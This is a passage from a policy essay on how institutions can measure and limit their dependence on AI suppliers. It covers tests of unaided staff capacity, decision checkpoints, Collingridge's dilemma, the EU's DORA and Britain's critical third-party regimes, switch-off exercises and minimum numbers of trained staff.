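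Planned exercises avoid some of the waiting. A draft of the Financial Stability Board's guidance for financial firms included adding AI-related cyber and technology risks to tests and exercises, according to Regulation Tomorrow. The board has since published 12 sound practices for firms (Lai, 2026, *FSB releases guidance for responsible AI adoption*). If staff work without AI during such an exercise, the firm can also measure their performance without it by counting the work they finish.

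### Gaming and cost

People have a reason to distort any measurement that affects their pay or reputation. Harvard Business Review's *When Using AI Leads to “Brain Fry”* (2026) reports that some firms reward staff for using more tokens, and that Meta counts AI-written lines of code when assessing engineers. Usage figures from such firms partly reflect employees' desire for a good review.

The better indicators can be gamed too. If managers know the date of a test without AI, they can have the difficult letters finished the day before. Staff who are rewarded for overruling AI can change a comma in every draft so that it counts as a correction. It would help to choose the test date at random and have someone other than the office's manager report the result. So would not tying anyone's pay to the result, at least while the aim is to find out what the office can do.

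Cost is a fair objection to measuring everything, and some regulators told the Financial Stability Board that surveys should have only a few high-value questions. But the most useful test, a day without AI, need not be expensive. If the invented office works 250 days a year, it answers 25,000 letters, and one day without AI would reduce that by at most 50, or 0.2%. A hospital could not accept a comparable loss in urgent care, so it would have to test in a simulator or on cases that could wait.

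### Setting a threshold without a baseline

Suppose the office runs its first test at the end of the third year and finds that it can answer 50 letters without AI. It could once answer 90, but nobody recorded that, so the manager can't tell whether the office has lost almost half its ability or was always this weak. Old records may show how many letters it answered before it had AI, but it may have had more staff or simpler letters then. The manager could compare the office with one that adopted AI later, if one exists, though the two may differ in other ways.

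The manager can still decide whether 50 letters a day is enough. If 60 a day concern rent, medicine or other urgent matters, 50 is too few. If only 30 are urgent, the office can manage for a while. A threshold based on what people need in an outage doesn't require a baseline, but someone has to decide which letters are urgent, and departments will be tempted to call all of theirs urgent.

A manager needs a baseline to see how fast results are changing. The office's result of 65 in the second year is above the threshold of 60, but it is 15 letters below the previous year's 80. At that rate, she could expect the office to fall below the threshold in about four months. A single test on an unusually hard day could produce a similar fall by chance, so she would want to repeat the test before acting.

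Recording a baseline takes almost no effort before people start using AI for a task, because everyone is already working without it and somebody only has to write down the results. Many offices have missed that chance for letters, but they still have it for some of the tasks they will later give to AI.

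## Points at which an institution could be made to choose

Suppose the director of the invented office learns that her staff can answer only 50 letters on a day without AI, although 60 are urgent. Nothing obliges her to act on this, so she may ask for another report in the spring and let everyone carry on.

A *checkpoint* would require her to decide whether reliance may continue or grow. It needs four parts that an ordinary review may not have, and each was missing from at least one of the earlier cases.

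| Part | In the office | Where it was missing |
|---|---|---|
| A trigger fixed in advance | Unaided output falls below 60 letters a day, or staff want to give AI a new kind of letter | Software firms could stop programmers practising without ever asking whether to keep the skill |
| A named decider | The director, who is not judged on the time AI saves | No public body was responsible for the combined dependence on GPS |
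| Evidence the decider must see | The latest test without AI, and the time needed to restore the old way | At Ithaca the ruling rested on passenger numbers, not on what a backup was worth |
| A real option to refuse | Money and staff to act on a refusal | Agencies had cancelled their other security tools before Microsoft's free year ended |

The office must also decide what happens if the director does nothing. If AI use can keep growing, her silence counts as approval and dependence continues to build. If all AI use stops, she causes the disruption she was trying to avoid. A sensible default is to hold use at its present level until she decides. She might then pay for training, return some letters to staff, or accept the risk in writing.

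### Too early to know, too late to change

A good trigger is hard to choose because of a dilemma that David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). People can easily change a technology while it is new, but they don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, they have built so much around it that changing it is slow and expensive. One of his examples was an early British royal commission on the motor car, which thought the most serious problem was dust from untarred roads.

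Sometimes, though, people know enough to act while it is still fairly easy to do so. US officials were in this position between the Volpe report on GPS in 2001 and the closure of Loran-C in 2010. Sweden's parliament was too when it acted to preserve access to cash.

An institution can try to schedule its checkpoint within that period. Suppose the office's AI supplier must give three months' notice before withdrawing its service. At the end of the second year, the office would need two months to get back to 90% of its normal output without AI, so it could be ready in time. A year later it would need five months, leaving it short of capacity for two months after the service ended. If the recovery time rises steadily, it would exceed the notice period about four months into the third year, so a review at the end of that year would come too late, however good its evidence.

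Collingridge advised favouring decisions that people can easily correct if they prove wrong. The office could apply this by keeping its standard letters up to date, so that the recovery time grows more slowly and the director has longer to decide.

### Registers and exit plans in European finance

Finance has some of the most detailed rules of this kind. The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, requires banks, insurers and other financial firms to keep a register of their contracts for information and communication technology. The register must show which contracts support a "critical or important" function, roughly one whose failure would seriously damage the firm's finances or services.

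A firm must tell its regulator when it plans a contract for a critical or important function, and also when an existing function has become critical or important. The second duty comes close to requiring a firm to report when reliance has turned into dependence. But the firm has to notice the change itself, and it may not if a department has given AI a little more work each month.

Before signing a contract for a critical function, the firm must consider whether the supplier would be hard to replace and whether it already supports other critical functions. The firm also needs a "sufficiently tested" exit plan for moving the work to another supplier or back in-house without disrupting the business.

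Rules like those in DORA could have helped the Pentagon before Claude spread through its contractors' products, because DORA makes firms assess whether long chains of subcontractors would stop them from monitoring the work. The check before signing could also have made agencies reconsider Microsoft's offer of a free year of security tools, since Microsoft already supplied much of their other software.

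These rules could miss the twelve departments' dependence on AI. If none of their tasks is critical, the concentration check doesn't apply to any of their contracts, even though losing all twelve tasks at once might be very serious. GPS itself would not appear in a register of contracts, because nobody signs a contract to receive the signal. And a bank can meet the exit rule by preparing to move from one AI supplier to another, which leaves it just as dependent on AI.

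An exit plan can also be weaker than it looks. RegTech Analyst's *How DORA redefines ICT exit planning for financial firms* reports a warning from Copla, a compliance company, that a firm may have every right to end a contract and still be unable to stop using the service in practice. Copla has an interest in selling help with exit planning, but the Pentagon's slow removal of Claude supports the warning.

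### Dependence that no single firm can see

Some suppliers become so critical that no single firm can adequately monitor or manage the risk they pose to the whole system, according to the Bank of England's *Critical third parties approach* (2024). Only a regulator or another body that can see many firms' records can set a checkpoint for this kind of shared dependency.

EU regulators combined the firms' registers to find the suppliers on which much of the industry relies, according to ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025). In November 2025 they designated 19 companies as critical. These include Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft, along with data centre operators, telecoms companies and specialist financial technology firms, according to TLT's *EU regulators designate critical ICT third-party providers under DORA*.

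The list does not include Anthropic, OpenAI or any other specialist AI developer. At a conference in Paris on 2 December 2026, officials said such companies would probably meet the criteria in future. Marc Andries, who directs the joint oversight, said AI companies had shown interest in joining, but there is no timetable, according to Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026). PYMNTS's *AI Providers Could Face Direct EU Financial Oversight* (2026) also reports that the rules could eventually apply to them. Until then, each bank must manage its own reliance on these developers, including when it uses their models through another company's software.

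Once a supplier is on the list, regulators can demand documents, inspect its premises and make recommendations. The supplier has 60 days to accept a recommendation or explain why it won't. As a last resort, national regulators can order financial firms to suspend or end their use of the service. But they must first consider whether stopping would endanger the firms' operations, and give the firms time to carry out their exit plans. The more the firms depend on a supplier, the harder this power is to use, which is another case of Collingridge's dilemma.

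The EU's powers are also weaker abroad. Regulators can inspect a site outside the EU only if the supplier consents and the other country's authority does not object. *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* (Clancy and Pielichata, 2026) reports doubts about how much control the rules give over American cloud companies. The same limits would apply to American AI developers.

### Britain's critical third parties

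In Britain the Treasury decides which suppliers count as *critical third parties*, usually on the regulators' recommendation. The first four, Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle, came under oversight on 13 July 2026, according to the FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026). On 17 November the Treasury added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3, as Wraight reported in *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties* (2026).

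None of the nine is a specialist AI developer. Some of them sell AI models, but oversight covers only the services that matter to the whole financial system, according to the UK government's *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers*. In January a parliamentary committee said the Treasury must designate the major AI and cloud providers by the end of 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties*. Of these, the Treasury had designated only the cloud providers by mid-November.

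A designated supplier must set a maximum tolerable level of disruption for each of its important services. It must also test whether it could keep those services running in severe but plausible conditions, and assess itself every year. The regulators can direct it to take or stop an action.

The Bank of England's *PS16/24* (2024), which sets out the final rules, also records a change that weakened them. In the draft, the regulators expected a supplier to make its limit compatible, as far as possible, with the limits its customers had set for their own services, but they later removed that expectation. A bank might therefore decide that its payments can stop for at most two hours while its supplier sets a limit of eight, and both could be following the rules. A supplier with thousands of customers could hardly match all their limits, but it could tell them its own, and the yearly self-assessment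 it must give them would be a good place to do so.

The British scheme was also slow to arrive, taking longer than programmers took to move from autocomplete to agents. According to HM Treasury (2024), the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee had been watching cloud providers since 2018 and warned in 2021 that reliance on a few of them could threaten financial stability. Parliament passed the law in 2023, and the first designations followed three years later.

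The next designations could be faster because the law now exists. Each decision can still take about six months, three months for the supplier to respond and three for the Treasury to decide, according to Linklaters' *UK lays out six month process to choose critical third parties*.

Satellite timing needed a checkpoint like this. In the 1990s, while Loran-C was still running, a regulator that collected timing plans from phone companies, banks and power grids could have seen that they all relied on one signal. British regulators could not have given orders to the US military, but they could have required these users to keep another source of time.

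### American rules for banks and federal buyers

US bank regulators are still taking comments, until 16 December, on their proposals for managing outside suppliers, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Regulators Extend Third-Party Risk Comment Deadline to Dec. 16* (2026). Federal banking agencies have left AI agents out of their guidance this year, while state attorneys general want Congress to do the opposite, as Pape reported in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (2026).

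In September, New York's financial regulator went further than its earlier guidance and asked firms to find out where several critical functions rely on one provider, according to *New York tells banks to find their single points of failure* (Pape, 2026). The head office of the twelve departments could usefully ask the same question, though a firm's answer covers only that firm.

In April 2025, the Office of Management and Budget told federal agencies, in memorandum M-25-22, to include protections against lock-in in their AI contracts, such as clear pricing and the right to take their data and models elsewhere. These terms make it cheaper to change suppliers. They could have strengthened an agency's position when Microsoft's free year ended, but they would not have preserved any way of working without the software.

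### Contracts and permissions that lapse

A contract that ends on a fixed date gives an institution a natural point at which to choose. But a date is not enough, since many agencies went on to pay after Microsoft's free year ended. Whoever makes the decision also needs evidence that covers more than the next budget.

In the earlier example with invented prices, the agency stayed with Microsoft because it looked only one year ahead. Over five years, staying costs 800 (five times 160) and going back costs 780 (five times 150, plus 30 once). If the agency had to compare five-year costs at renewal, it could take the free year, leave afterwards and spend less than agencies that stayed or never accepted the offer.

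Newer contracts may offer no point at which an institution has to choose. Under OpenAI's current agreement with the US government, an agency can leave whenever it likes, but it can also use ten times as much AI next year without signing anything. A spending limit could create such a point if someone had to approve each doubling in spending.

An institution can also set an end date on its permission to use AI for a task, whatever the contract says. The office might let AI draft housing letters for a year, then stop unless the director renews the permission. This works for free tools too, and would have worked for the clerk's chatbot, provided the manager knew about it.

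### Exercises with the tool switched off

Existing rules mostly test the supplier. British scenario tests check whether a cloud company could keep its service going, and DORA lets several firms pool their tests of how well a shared supplier withstands attack. A switch-off exercise tests whether the customer could work without the service.

To turn an exercise into a checkpoint, the institution has to set a pass mark beforehand and say who must act on a failure. The office might require 60 letters on a day without AI. If it manages 50, the director has a month to choose between more training, more staff and less AI. Without a pass mark, people can easily decide afterwards that 50 was good enough.

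These exercises would have worked best where a skill was fading. Programmers would have found out which tasks they could no longer finish, and clinics could have checked for a drop like the one in Poland without waiting for a trial. The warning would have come after people had lost some practice but before experienced staff retired. For satellite timing, the jamming trials proposed by the Royal Academy of Engineering would have done the same for many industries at once.

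The Pentagon would have learned more about its exit from Claude by moving one product to another model as a trial than by holding a one-day exercise. Staff can put up with a day's interruption without finding out how long it takes to replace a model inside many products.

### Keeping enough trained people

Some institutions set a minimum number of people who can do the work without AI. Suppose each trained person in the office can answer ten letters a day that way. The 60 urgent letters then need six people at work. If each person is away one day in five, the office needs eight trained people to have six present on an average day.

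When a resignation or retirement would bring the number below eight, the director must hire or train someone, or record that she accepts the shortfall. This rule would reveal losses that no test of individual skill can detect, such as those in the shrinking software team and among the reassigned military planners.

A headcount of trained people can mislead if their training was long ago, as the pilots' trouble with radio beacons suggests. Aviation's rules on manual flying require recent practice. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission also requires reactor operators to work at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts each quarter to keep an active licence. The office could count only people who had passed a test without AI in the past year.

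### Cost, delay and paperwork

Somebody has to pay for checkpoints even when nothing goes wrong. Financial News' *Regulators seek views on how to recover cost of overseeing cloud providers* (2026) reports that British regulators are asking for views until 19 January 2027 on how to recover the cost of overseeing critical suppliers. When the regulators consulted on the rules, suppliers wanted to reuse their existing tests and certificates, while their customers wanted more information and accountability.

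The staff time required depends on how many uses have a checkpoint. If an organisation has 200 uses of AI and a proper decision on each takes 20 hours, checking all of them every year takes 4,000 hours, or about two full-time jobs. If losing the AI would cause serious harm in ten of those uses, checking those ten takes 200 hours a year. For the other 190, it may be enough to count how many rely on the same supplier, since harmless tasks can add up to dependence, as in the twelve departments.

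Delay is harder in a competitive market. A firm that stops to test its staff may lose customers to one that doesn't, much as Hila's careful users of AI fall behind careless ones. A regulator can reduce this pressure by requiring every firm to stop and test, though not if the rivals are in another country. Firms can also keep using AI at the present level during a review and delay only increases in use. If the tool was safe all along, even that delay will have lost the firm money for no benefit.

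The trade body UK Finance (2024) warned that prescriptive rules could stifle innovation. Its members would be subject to the rules, so it had reason to prefer light ones. But it broadly supported scenario tests, limits on disruption and proof that a service can be replaced, which are the measures that matter most here.

Firms may also treat a checkpoint as paperwork. The closure of Loran-C had a trigger and a named official with the power to refuse, but that official, the Secretary of Homeland Security, simply gave the required certificate. A test result is harder to get around with paperwork, especially if someone outside the department ran the test. Regulators could ask a bank when it last held a switch-off exercise and how much work its staff completed during it, rather than whether it has a plan.

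It is too early to know whether DORA has made firms safer or mainly added paperwork. Outside suppliers caused a third of ICT failures in the first annual report under the act (Walker, 2026, *Third parties cause third of ICT failures, Dora report shows*). That is a reason to pay attention to suppliers, but we can't tell whether the rules are working without an earlier report for comparison.

Official lists of critical providers also have gaps. Morgan Lewis' *DORA EU regulators announce list of critical ICT third party providers* (2025) notes that some companies missing from the EU list arguably met the criteria, and that a global outage struck on the day the list came out. A bank can also come to depend on AI through a supplier that doesn't sell technology, such as a company that uses AI to answer the bank's letters. Morrison Foerster's *EBA Publishes Updated Guidelines on Third-Party Risk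 Management* (2026) reports that new European Banking Authority guidelines cover such services.

### When the fallback is less safe than the tool

Practising without AI can harm the people the institution serves. Suppose a clinic does 1,000 colonoscopies a year and switches its software off for 50 of them to keep its doctors in practice. If the software adds 8.1 percentage points to the detection rate, as the meta-analysis of trials found, doctors will miss adenomas in about four patients that they would have found with the software on. The clinic would need good evidence that practising this way prevents a larger harm.

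A clinic might avoid most of the harm that unaided sessions could do to patients by testing doctors on recorded videos instead, as airlines test pilots in simulators. These tests can show whether doctors still notice growths, but not how carefully they move the camera. The clinic could also have a second doctor watch the screen during unaided sessions, which costs more but protects the patients.

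For some tasks, an institution will be right to give up the old method. If AI becomes much better than any doctor and several independent suppliers offer it, a clinic might postpone examinations during an outage instead of doing them unaided. It would then need to know how long patients could safely wait, and to reconsider the decision if those suppliers merged or moved into the same data centre.
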